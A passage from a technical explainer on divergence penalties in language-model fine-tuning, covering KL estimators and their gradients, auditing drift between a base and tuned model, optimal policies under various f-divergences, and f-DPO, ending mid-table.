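Each token adds 0.01 nats to reverse KL. Chi-squared grows exponentially with length. If tokens are independent, 1 + chi-squared for a sequence is the product of the per-token values, so at 1.02 per token it reaches about 4 × 10⁸ after 1,000 tokens. Real tokens depend on one another, so the product isn't exact, but the growth is still exponential. Total variation cannot exceed 1 and is close to 1 by 1,000 tokens, so at that length it hardly distinguishes a model with this slight bias from one that has changed completely.

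The compounding also determines how many samples each estimate needs. At 1,000 tokens, the log ratio averages 10 over the tuned model's responses with a standard deviation of 4.5, so 100 responses give reverse KL to within about 0.45. Estimating chi-squared from these responses means averaging t itself, and about half of that average comes from responses with a log ratio above 29, which the tuned model produces less than once in 100,000 draws. An estimate from 100 responses will usually be less than a tenth of the true value, so a safety check that relied on it would understate the drift. Averaging (t − 1)² over base responses is also valid in principle, but the base model would produce those high-ratio responses only about once in 10¹⁸ draws.

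A per-token limit is therefore incomplete without a length. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over a 20-token answer and 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Under the two-outcome bound, the probability of a harmful response could rise from one in a million to about 2 percent at 0.2 nats and 76 percent at 10 nats. Keeping the 1,000-token answer to 0.1 nats in total would require an average of 0.0001 nats per token.

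GRPO is a popular training algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In the form that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes, it adds up the penalties for drift on each token and divides the sum by the response's length. A long response can therefore drift further in total than a short one for the same penalty.

### Three estimators of reverse KL

Most training code estimates reverse KL with one of three formulas, named k1, k2 and k3 after a blog post by Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Each takes a token or response drawn from the tuned model:

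- k1 = ln t
- k2 = ½(ln t)²
- k3 = ln t + 1/t − 1

The first formula, k1, applies the definition of reverse KL to one sample. Its average is correct, but individual values can be negative, and a small KL is what remains after large positive and negative values cancel. The second formula removes the negative values by squaring, which introduces some bias. The third formula adds 1/t − 1 to k1, which makes every value zero or more. The added term averages zero under the tuned model, so the average stays correct.

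How noisy they are depends on the drift. The table shows two normal distributions with variance 1 and different means, for which these figures all have exact formulas.

| True KL | k1, standard deviation | k2, average | k2, standard deviation | k3, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.00501 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 17.5 | 17 | 148 |

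At a KL of 0.005 nats, the k1 estimator needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. k3 loses this advantage at about 0.63 nats and is nearly useless at 5 nats. A single token usually drifts by much less than 0.63 nats, but a long response may drift by much more, so k3 is suitable for estimating the KL of each token but not of a whole response.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured the problem on GPT-2, a small older model, after tuning it to write positive film reviews. The experiment drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one continuation per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 applied to whole responses gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The larger standard deviation came from negative reviews that the base model often wrote and the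 tuned model almost never did, for which 1/t is very large. The paper attributes k3's low average to numerical instability in calculating 1/t − 1.

When the two models are almost identical, rounding can hide the difference between them. Amos gives a case in which the true log ratio is 10⁻⁸, but the two log-probabilities round to the same number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so all three estimators return zero. Subtracting the models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities preserves the difference in this case. A measured drift of exactly zero may therefore be due to rounding, especially in the lower-precision formats common in training.

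### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Estimating the KL and letting software differentiate the estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) showed this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and found the mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

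Changing the parameters changes the log ratio of each response, but it also changes how often the model gives that response. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the second effect. The true gradient of reverse KL is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of ln t × ∇ln π, where ∇ln π is the direction that makes the response likelier. Differentiating each estimator gives something different:

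- k1 gives ∇ln π. This averages zero, since probabilities must still sum to 1, so the penalty adds noise and has no effect on average.
- k2 gives ln t × ∇ln π, the correct gradient, even though its value is biased.
- k3 gives (1 − 1/t) × ∇ln π, which is on average the gradient of forward KL.

k2 and k3 differ greatly for tokens that tuning has suppressed. If tuning has made a token ten times more likely, k2 pushes its probability down with weight 2.3 and k3 with weight 0.9. If tuning has made it a hundred times less likely, k2 pushes its probability back up with weight 4.6 and k3 with weight 99. A developer who differentiates k3 believes the penalty is reverse KL but is training with forward KL.

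A second way to apply the penalty is to subtract β times the estimate from the reward, treating the estimate as a plain number instead of differentiating it. Reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by ∇ln π, so using k1 in the reward gives exactly the right gradient. Using k3 adds the term 1/t × ∇ln π, whose average is minus the gradient of forward KL, so the penalty pushes reverse KL down but forward KL up.

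*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3 in both positions. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and the models always learned from fresh samples.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
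| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama scored 16 percent higher on mathematics and 4 percent higher on those sciences. The two stable configurations also stabilised training on out-of-date samples in the same paper's number-puzzle experiment. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient in that experiment, so an unbiased gradient cannot fully explain the stability.

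Tang and Munos's other pitfall is penalizing each token separately, using only its own log ratio. An early token also affects which contexts come later, and so how much KL the rest of the response will accumulate. The gradient of whole-response reverse KL therefore weights each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses this full sum, and reports more problems solved within 16 attempts and less drift in its main large-model experiment.

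Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite, arguing that in long reasoning with reliable rewards, penalizing each token for all later divergence does not help. Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6 percent over seven sets of questions, while GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2 percent. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about the penalty alone. The better choice probably depends on the task.

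### Using more than the sampled token

All three estimators use only the probability of each sampled token, although both models also computed a probability for every other token. Amini and colleagues keep the sampled text as context but replace each token's log ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. The estimate is still unbiased, it can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

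The same substitution in the gradient made training steadier. Eighteen models were trained with each version at different values of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76 percent were trained with the new estimator.

The drawback is memory, since storing two full next-token distributions for every position means hundreds of thousands of numbers per token. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimator reduces this to roughly k numbers. For reverse KL, it works as follows at each position:

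1. Add up π ln(π/π0) exactly over the k tokens that the tuned model considers most likely.
2. Draw one token from the remaining ones, and multiply its log ratio by their total probability under the tuned model.
3. Add a correction term that is always zero in value but has a nonzero gradient, without which the first two steps would push probability from the top k tokens to the rest.

For forward KL, the top k tokens and the extra draw come from the reference model. The estimates of the value and gradient at each position are unbiased for any k. Setting k to zero gives an ordinary sampled estimate, and setting it to the vocabulary size gives the exact KL.

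In the search-engine experiment, replacing k3 with the top-k estimator of forward KL (k = 32) raised the average score from 34.8 to 42.3 percent. Differentiating k3 already gives the gradient of forward KL on average, so the improvement comes mainly from less noise. Both versions penalised distance from a moving average of the model's recent parameters, so the result is evidence about how to estimate KL but not about which fixed base to stay near.

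Dropping the second step and keeping only the top k tokens scored almost the same, at 42.2 percent, but it would be a mistake for measuring drift because the truncated sum can be negative. Suppose the base model gives one token 99 percent and the tuned model gives it 90 percent, with every other token becoming ten times likelier. The top token contributes −0.086 nats and the others contribute 0.230, so the true KL is 0.144 nats, but keeping only the top token would give −0.086.

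### Combining total variation and KL

With full next-token distributions, total variation at each token is as easy to calculate as KL, so there is less need to bound it with Pinsker's inequality. For small changes, KL is about half of chi-squared, which is why Pinsker's bound is nearly exact when every token's probability changes by the same proportion and the tokens that go up hold half of the total probability. The two-token example above fits this pattern, and its total variation is 0.0707 against a bound of 0.0708. If instead a single token rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, total variation is 0.0099 and the bound is 0.13, nearly fourteen times as large.

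Li and colleagues encounter the second kind of change in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, so a token's probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.001. KL is then about 5.9 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.7 on total variation, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

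Trust Region Masking controls drift between the copy of the model that generates responses (the sampler) and the copy being trained (the learner). The sampler's responses give only an estimate of how an update will change the learner's reward, and the standard bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the response length. For 4,096 tokens and a KL of at most 0.0001 at every token, the bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful because the reward cannot exceed 1.

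The error at each position depends on how much the two models differ in choosing the next token and in generating the text before it. Total variation is better for measuring the next-token difference because it avoids the loss in Pinsker's inequality, but KL can be better for the preceding text. For example, a total variation of up to 0.005 per token adds up to a bound of 5 over 1,000 tokens, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. If the KL is 0.0001 nats per token, the sum over the same length is 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation at about 0.22.

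Li and colleagues calculate several such combinations and keep the smallest. In their example, the whole-response KL is 0.01 and the whole-response total variation is 0.05. The best bound from KL alone is 8.2, and including total variation lowers it to 4.1. This is 409 times smaller than 1,677 but still above the maximum reward of 1. Halving both total variation figures would lower the bound to about 1.

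In training, the method calculates the exact KL at every token and discards a whole response from the update if any token's KL exceeds a threshold. Discarding only that token would leave the models as far apart as before. On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, a limit of 0.05 on the largest token KL kept training stable, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together, because the limit on the largest detects isolated jumps and the limit on the average detects slow accumulation.

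The formal guarantee requires every context the model could reach to meet the threshold, and no sample can establish that. The method also discards long responses more often, since they have more tokens that might fail.

### What an outsider can measure

An auditor may have far less access than a developer, but can still use responses alone to estimate the Wasserstein distance and how often each model shows a given behaviour. A difference in those rates gives a lower bound on every f-divergence through the two-outcome inequality. A classifier trained to tell the two models' responses apart gives another lower bound. If it is right 80 percent of the time on new responses, half from each model, total variation is at least 0.6 and KL in either direction is at least 0.72.

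Responses alone can't give an upper bound on a divergence. Long responses almost never repeat, so we can't estimate their individual probabilities from how often they appear. A behaviour that never appears in 10,000 responses could still have a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

Some services also return the probability of each token they generate. If the base model's weights are public, the auditor can run the base model on the same responses and estimate reverse KL or total variation. Forward KL requires the service to score text the auditor supplies, which is a separate feature. Developers who keep both models private could still cooperate, because, as Amos shows, each model needs to provide only two numbers per sampled token.

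The samples must come from the distribution whose probabilities the auditor uses. The documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library warns that k3 computed on tokens from any other source estimates neither KL divergence. This error would occur if a service excluded unlikely tokens when generating but reported probabilities from before the exclusion.

With the top k probabilities at each position, the auditor can merge all tokens missing from either model's list into one outcome, "other". By the data processing inequality, the divergence between these shortened distributions is a lower bound on the true divergence at that position. In the 99-to-90-percent example above, the bound equals the full 0.144 nats. But if one token within "other" became a thousand times more likely and the rest of "other" lost the same total probability, the shortened distributions would not change.

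With full weights for both models, the auditor can compute exact next-token divergences in any context, and can therefore use Amini and colleagues' estimator in both directions. The auditor can also search for the contexts where the models differ most. Whole-response chi-squared still depends on responses too rare to sample, and the largest ratio the search finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

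## What kind of model does each penalty produce?

Training with a drift penalty aims for the model that maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence from the base. For a given reward, we can work out this ideal model under any f-divergence, and the results differ widely. In the example below, the same β leaves a rare answer at 3.5 percent under chi-squared and raises it to 80 percent under forward KL.

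### The general solution

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Per unit of probability moved, the expected reward changes by the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty changes by β times the difference between the two values of f′(t), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the best model no such move helps, so r − βf′(t) must be the same for every response that has any probability left. This common value, λ, is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the density ratio gives

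t(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′. Wu and colleagues derive this formula for RLHF, *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) for reinforcement learning more generally, and Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, for choosing among predictive models, with a loss in place of the reward. The table writes z for (r − λ)/β, and W for the Lambert function, where W(x) is the number w that satisfies w·eʷ = x.

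| Penalty | f′(t) | Density ratio in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln t + 1 | exp(r/β), divided by its average under the base |
| Forward KL | −1/t | β/(λ − r) |
| Jeffreys | ln t + 1 − 1/t | 1/W(exp(1 − z)) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ ln(2t/(1 + t)) | exp(2z)/(2 − exp(2z)) |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | 1 + z/2, or 0 if that is negative |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 2t + ln t − 1 | ½W(2exp(1 + z)) |
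| Total variation | −½ below t = 1, ½ above | 0, 1, or a share of the freed probability |

Reverse KL multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the reward. Chi-squared uses a linear function and gives zero probability to any response whose reward is more than 2β below λ. The mixed penalty behaves like chi-squared for responses that become more likely and like reverse KL for those that become less likely, so it never reduces a response's probability to zero.

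Total variation works differently because f′ takes only two values. Moving probability from a response at or below its base probability to the best-scoring response raises the penalty by β per unit. This is worthwhile if the first response's reward is more than β below the best one. Every response that far below the best loses all its probability to it, and the rest stay unchanged.

Each prompt has its own λ, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. For most penalties, λ has no formula, but raising it lowers every density ratio, so bisection can find it, as *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) does for one family of divergences. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so training follows gradients toward the solution instead and may stop well short of it.

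### One reward, seven models

The three-answer base model from earlier has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Suppose the third answer has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.2. With reverse KL, the third answer's weight is 0.01 × exp(1/0.2), or 1.48. The other two have a combined weight of 0.99, so the third answer's probability becomes 1.48/2.47, or 0.60.

The table gives the same result for the other penalties. The third column repeats the calculation with a third answer that starts at one in a million. The last column gives the largest density ratio that each penalty permits when rewards range from 0 to 1.

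| Penalty, β = 0.2 | Third answer, from 0.01 | Third answer, from 0.000001 | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.99996 | 0.99995 | No limit |
| Forward KL | 0.80 | 0.80 | No limit |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.00015 | 148 |
| Jeffreys | 0.28 | 0.000056 | 56 |
| Chi-squared | 0.035 | 0.0000035 | 3.5 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.029 | 0.0000030 | 3.0 |

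Under forward KL, the third answer ends with probability 0.80 however rare it was at the start. Forward KL is an average over the base model's responses, so making a rare response common adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty comes from making the common answers less likely, and it stops the shift when they have about 0.2 left between them. Reverse KL limits how much an answer's probability can be multiplied, so an answer that starts 10,000 times rarer also ends up thousands of times rarer.

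The limits follow from the general solution. Density ratios average 1 under the base, so the smallest is at most 1. If rewards span a range R, f′ at the largest ratio exceeds f′(1) by at most R/β. The largest ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β) for reverse KL and 1 + R/(2β) for chi-squared. Forward KL limits the ratio only if R is smaller than β. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a limit of roughly 1 + R/β for its mixed penalty, which halves the chi-squared part. Without the halving, the limit is below 1 + R/(2β).

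The gap between these limits grows quickly as β falls. At β = 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1, reverse KL allows a response to become up to 485 million times more likely, while chi-squared allows only up to 11 times. The paper's guarantees against overoptimisation rely on this property of the mixed penalty.

The implementation can also change which solution training approaches. The k3 estimator has the gradient of forward KL when it is used in the loss, so if each of the three answers were a single token, training would approach 0.80 instead of the 0.60 that reverse KL implies.

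### Equal β is not equal strictness

Lowering β for chi-squared to about 0.0084 would raise the probability of the third answer to 0.60, the same as under reverse KL. The two models would then be identical, because every penalty treats the first two answers alike when their rewards are equal, so the probability of the third answer fully describes the model. The table therefore does not show that chi-squared makes better or more cautious models than reverse KL.

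The same is true whenever a program marks answers only as right or wrong. On a single prompt, all the smooth penalties can produce the same set of models, and the divergence only changes which β leads to which model. The divergence still matters across many prompts, because they share one β. No value of β would make forward KL treat the one-in-a-hundred and one-in-a-million answers the way reverse KL does.

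One way to make penalties comparable is to match them for small changes. *Transport f divergences* (2025) notes that every smooth f-divergence is close to f″(1)/2 times chi-squared when two distributions are nearly equal, where f″(1) is the second derivative of f at 1. Two penalties are therefore equally strict for small changes if β × f″(1) is the same for both. Each β in the table matches reverse KL at β = 0.2.

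| Penalty | f″(1) | Matching β | Third answer, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ¼ | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Chi-squared | 2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 3 | 0.067 | 0.07 |

Jeffreys has moved from well below reverse KL to above it. So if a paper finds Jeffreys more cautious at equal β, the reason may only be that Jeffreys's f has twice the curvature of reverse KL's. Gaps remain because a rise from 1 percent to 60 is a large change. If reverse KL had a β of 10 and the others matched it, all six penalties would give the third answer 1.1 percent.

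For large changes, we can match the outcome instead. Daunas and colleagues prove that a penalty and a hard limit on the same divergence have the same solution if the limit equals the divergence the penalised model reaches. Their theorem requires f to be strictly convex and differentiable, which excludes total variation. It also requires every density ratio to be positive, which chi-squared can violate. When these conditions hold, each value of β corresponds to one limit, and varying β gives the best reward available at each level of drift. But each penalty's limit is in its own units, so comparing penalties requires a common scale, such as average reward or one divergence measured on every model.

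Suppose the three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and we adjust each β until the model's average reward is 0.7. The base model's average is 0.402.

| Penalty | β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared | 0.27 | 0.130 | 0.849 | 0.021 |
| Reverse KL | 0.43 | 0.132 | 0.841 | 0.027 |
| Forward KL | 0.32 | 0.158 | 0.708 | 0.133 |
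| Total variation, limited to 0.298 | | 0.202 | 0.490 | 0.308 |

These differences are due to the divergence itself. Chi-squared and reverse KL give almost the same model here, although they looked very different at equal β. Both reach the target mostly through the second answer, which is common and nearly as good as the top one. Forward KL makes much more use of the rare top answer, and total variation moves probability only to that answer. Total variation needs a hard limit here because no penalty weight singles out this model. A β just below 1 eliminates the first answer, a β just above 1 changes nothing, and at exactly 1, moving any amount of probability in between is equally good.

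Daunas and colleagues also show that transforming the loss can make problems with different divergences equivalent. For language models, replacing reverse KL with another smooth divergence has the same effect as keeping reverse KL and reshaping the reward. Forward KL corresponds to a reward of −β ln(λ − r), which exaggerates differences near the top of the scale. In the example, the step from 0.8 to 1 is a quarter as large as the step from 0 to 0.8. After reshaping, the upper step is about one and a half times as large as the lower one under forward KL, but only a tenth as large under chi-squared. Forward KL therefore makes the model depend heavily on how accurate the reward is for the highest-scoring responses.

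### From reverse KL to Direct Preference Optimization

Many developers never train a separate reward model. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which learns directly from pairs of responses in which a person or a model preferred one, the winner, to the other, the loser. DPO comes from running the reverse KL solution backwards. If the best model for reward r has density ratio exp(r/β)/Z, then any model is the best one for the reward

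r = β ln t + β ln Z

where Z is the normalising constant. The usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the winner a probability of σ(r_w − r_l) of being preferred, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the subscripts w and l stand for winner and loser. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of two given texts under two models:

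loss = −ln σ(β ln t_w − β ln t_l)

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to other divergences with a method called f-DPO. The general solution gives r = βf′(t) + λ, and λ cancels just as Z did, so the new loss replaces ln t with f′(t).

The cancellation fails if the best model gives some responses zero probability. For those responses, r − βf′(t) can be less than λ instead of equal to it, because their probability cannot fall any further. In the Lagrangian, this slack is a separate term for each response, and the terms for winner and loser do not cancel. Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be undefined at zero. For all the divergences they accept, f′ falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero. Raising a response's probability from zero would then reduce the penalty at an infinite rate, so the best model gives every response some probability.

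Chi-squared fails this test because its f′ is finite at zero, where it equals −2. In the first example, at any β below 0.005, the tuned model gives both wrong answers zero probability. The model would be the same whether their rewards were 0 or −10, so we cannot recover the rewards from it. Total variation fails more severely, because its f′ is the same for a response that has become twice as likely as for one that has become a million times as likely. Adding reverse KL to chi-squared fixes the problem, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that any positive weight on the KL part is enough.

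f-DPO losses can push the two probabilities in quite different ways. Suppose that β is 0.1 and people prefer the winner 90 percent of the time. The loss is then lowest when f′(t_w) − f′(t_l) is 22. For ordinary DPO, the winner's density ratio has to be 3.5 billion times the loser's, which is possible for long texts. Under forward KL, making the loser 23 times less likely is enough, but raising the winner alone never is, because that adds at most 1 to the required 22. The mixed penalty can get there by making the winner 11 times likelier.

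### When the winner also becomes less likely

DPO constrains only the difference between winner and loser, so the probabilities of both can fall together. Developers often see this happen, and the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by proving that the f-DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the preference data, typically two per prompt. The loss therefore does not determine how strongly training penalises drift on all other responses.

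They also show that f doesn't have to be convex. If f is continuously differentiable and f′ has a limit at zero, the DPO derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. They can therefore choose f(t) = ½(ln t)², which is the expression in the k2 estimator but averaged over the base model's responses. The result, SquaredPO, is DPO with β divided by the density ratio, so the effective β grows as the tuned model makes a response rarer.

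Their criterion for resisting displacement is that f should have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The function t ln t has its minimum at 0.37. They show that if the penalty covers only the responses in the data, and some response outside the data scores at least as well, the best model gives every response in the data at most 37 percent of its base probability. But the criterion is flawed, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the loss. For example, t ln t − t + 1 gives the same DPO loss as t ln t but has its minimum at exactly 1, so ordinary DPO passes the test with one function and fails it with the other. The proof shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that it causes it.

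The experiments are better evidence for SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues used it to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tracked the density ratios of the winning summaries and found less displacement than with DPO. Overall performance was competitive with DPO's.

### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested f-DPO on film reviews, using GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier as the reward. At the same divergence, f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though PPO trained on the true reward. But PPO was unstable when the reward included the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. The paper's penalty formula also averages f(t) over the tuned model's responses, while the definition averages over the base model's. Some of f-DPO's advantage may therefore come from a poorly constructed baseline.

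The second experiment tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The α-divergences in the table lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1). Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are not repeats.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
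|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Reverse KL produced the most accurate and least varied model, and forward KL produced the least accurate and most varied. Forward KL's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing which of two responses people preferred, so its model had learned very little. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. If so, the standard error is about 3 points, and reverse KL beat Jensen-Shannon by a single pair. The 13-point gap between the two KL directions is too large to be noise.

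The gap may not be due to the direction of KL. The table has one model per divergence, the penalties aren't matched for strictness, and a model that had learned little from the preference data would also keep more of its base's variety. A fairer test would vary β for each divergence and compare variety at equal accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also prove that tuning cannot change a model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right, by more than 2√(2KL). The bound is of little practical use, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, once KL exceeds 0.125.

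### What the 2026 theory adds

Wu and colleagues (ICML 2026) study how quickly a model can approach its ideal while learning the reward from preferences. In each of T rounds, the model gives two responses, receives a preference between them and updates. The regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the model's penalised objective and the best possible value.

They prove that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, for every f that meets the f-DPO condition. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the average shortfall per round becomes very small. Their algorithm adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when that estimate is still uncertain. A second algorithm, which avoids calculating the uncertainty, gets within a constant divided by T of the best value. An earlier analysis of forward KL had only established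 a rate of 1/√T, so the new result removes an apparent disadvantage of that penalty. The proofs assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of a finite set of candidates.

Since the rate is the same for every f, the divergences differ only in a constant that multiplies it. This constant is the largest value of 1/(t × f″(t)) over all responses and candidate rewards. It equals 1 for reverse KL. Wu and colleagues show that it is below 1 for Jeffreys and the mixed chi-squared penalty, and at least 1 for forward KL, where it equals the largest density ratio. For the reward in the β = 0.2 example, the constant is 0.34 for the mixed penalty, 0.97 for Jeffreys, 1 for reverse KL and 80 for forward KL, which is large enough that it could easily matter more than the shared rate.

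Much of the advantage of the mixed penalty and Jeffreys comes from comparing penalties at equal β. The regret bound is proportional to a constant divided by β. Near the base model, where t is close to 1, that constant is 1/f″(1). Matching the penalties' strictness also divides β by f″(1), so the two factors cancel and every penalty has the same bound. The same problem affects the paper's simulations, which used ten possible responses and a synthetic reward and found smaller shortfalls for both penalties than for reverse KL.

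The theorem also measures each model's regret against the optimum for its own penalty. In the β = 0.2 example, a model with no regret gives the third answer 3 percent of the time under the chi-squared-plus-KL penalty and 80 percent of the time under forward KL. The theorem gives a developer no basis for choosing between these two models.

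## Does reverse KL narrow a model and forward KL keep it broad?

Textbooks correctly describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, but they are describing a different problem from reward training, and only part of the description applies to it. Many developers expect the two penalties to behave as the textbooks describe when they tune a language model. Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment seemed to support this, since forward KL produced its most varied model.

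### Fitting one peak to two

In this example, the target is made of two equally likely bell curves, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. We approximate it with a single bell curve whose centre and width we can choose. Forward KL here means KL(target ‖ approximation).

| Approximation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve centred on 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
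| Narrow curve on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over samples from the target, and half of those come from each peak, so a curve that covers only one peak has a very high forward KL. The curve with the lowest forward KL is wide enough to cover both, although it puts 25 percent of its probability within 1 of zero, where the target has only 2 percent. Reverse KL averages over the curve's own samples. A curve that covers only one peak produces no samples near the other, so its reverse KL is just ln 2, because it is twice as high as the target around the peak it covers.

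This result holds only when the curve cannot match the target. If we allowed two peaks, both divergences would reach zero at the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) simulated both cases in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The single bell curve behaved as the textbooks predict. A distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome ended up close to the two-peaked target under either divergence.

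On any one prompt, a language model is flexible enough to split its probability between two answers. Its limits come from using the same parameters for every prompt and from training that stops early. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, comes closest to the textbook problem because the target is fixed and the small model may be unable to match it. With enough capacity and training, forward and reverse KL should give the same result there too.

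In 2023, Go and colleagues tested f-DPG, a method that trains a language model towards a target distribution fixed in advance, using any f-divergence. No divergence was best throughout. Some matched the target preferences more closely and others kept more variety, while Jensen-Shannon balanced the two well and often did much better than forward KL. The differences persisted in larger models. Each of these divergences is zero only when the model matches the target, so for the results to differ, the models must have stopped short of it, which is when the choice of divergence matters.

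### With a reward, the penalty helps choose the target

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) object to the textbook intuition because reward training has no target that is independent of the penalty. Under a reverse KL penalty, the target contains the factor exp(reward/β), so changing β changes the target. They prove that under a forward KL penalty, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the training gradient is not the gradient of forward KL towards any fixed distribution. The model therefore has no target to cover, so the usual reason for expecting a forward KL penalty to be mass-covering doesn't apply.

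Suppose two correct answers, y₁ and y₂, both earn the reward r. Dividing one optimal probability by the other, with the formulas from the previous section, gives

reverse KL: π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π0(y₁)exp(r/β)/Z] / [π0(y₂)exp(r/β)/Z] = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)

forward KL: π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [βπ0(y₁)/(λ − r)] / [βπ0(y₂)/(λ − r)] = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)

When two answers have the same reward, both penalties preserve the base model's odds between them, whatever the value of β. The same holds for the other smooth f-divergences as long as both answers keep some probability, because the optimal ratio of tuned to base probability depends on a response only through its reward. For reverse KL, this can be understood through the Bayesian view in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The base model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, so two answers with equal reward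 have equal evidence and their odds don't change.

For example, suppose the base model gives one correct proof 50 percent of the time, a second correct proof 1 percent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. As β approaches zero, the tuned model's probabilities for the two proofs approach about 98 and 2 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because one of two equally good answers gets nearly all the probability. But the second proof is twice as common as before, and the ratio between the two proofs is still 50 to 1. The equal-reward result therefore explains why training fails to add variety among correct answers, but not why it would destroy any.

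Unequal rewards can do that. In the next table, the base model gives two good answers the same probability, but one has a slightly higher reward.

| Reward gap divided by β | Worse answer's probability, reverse KL | Worse answer's probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
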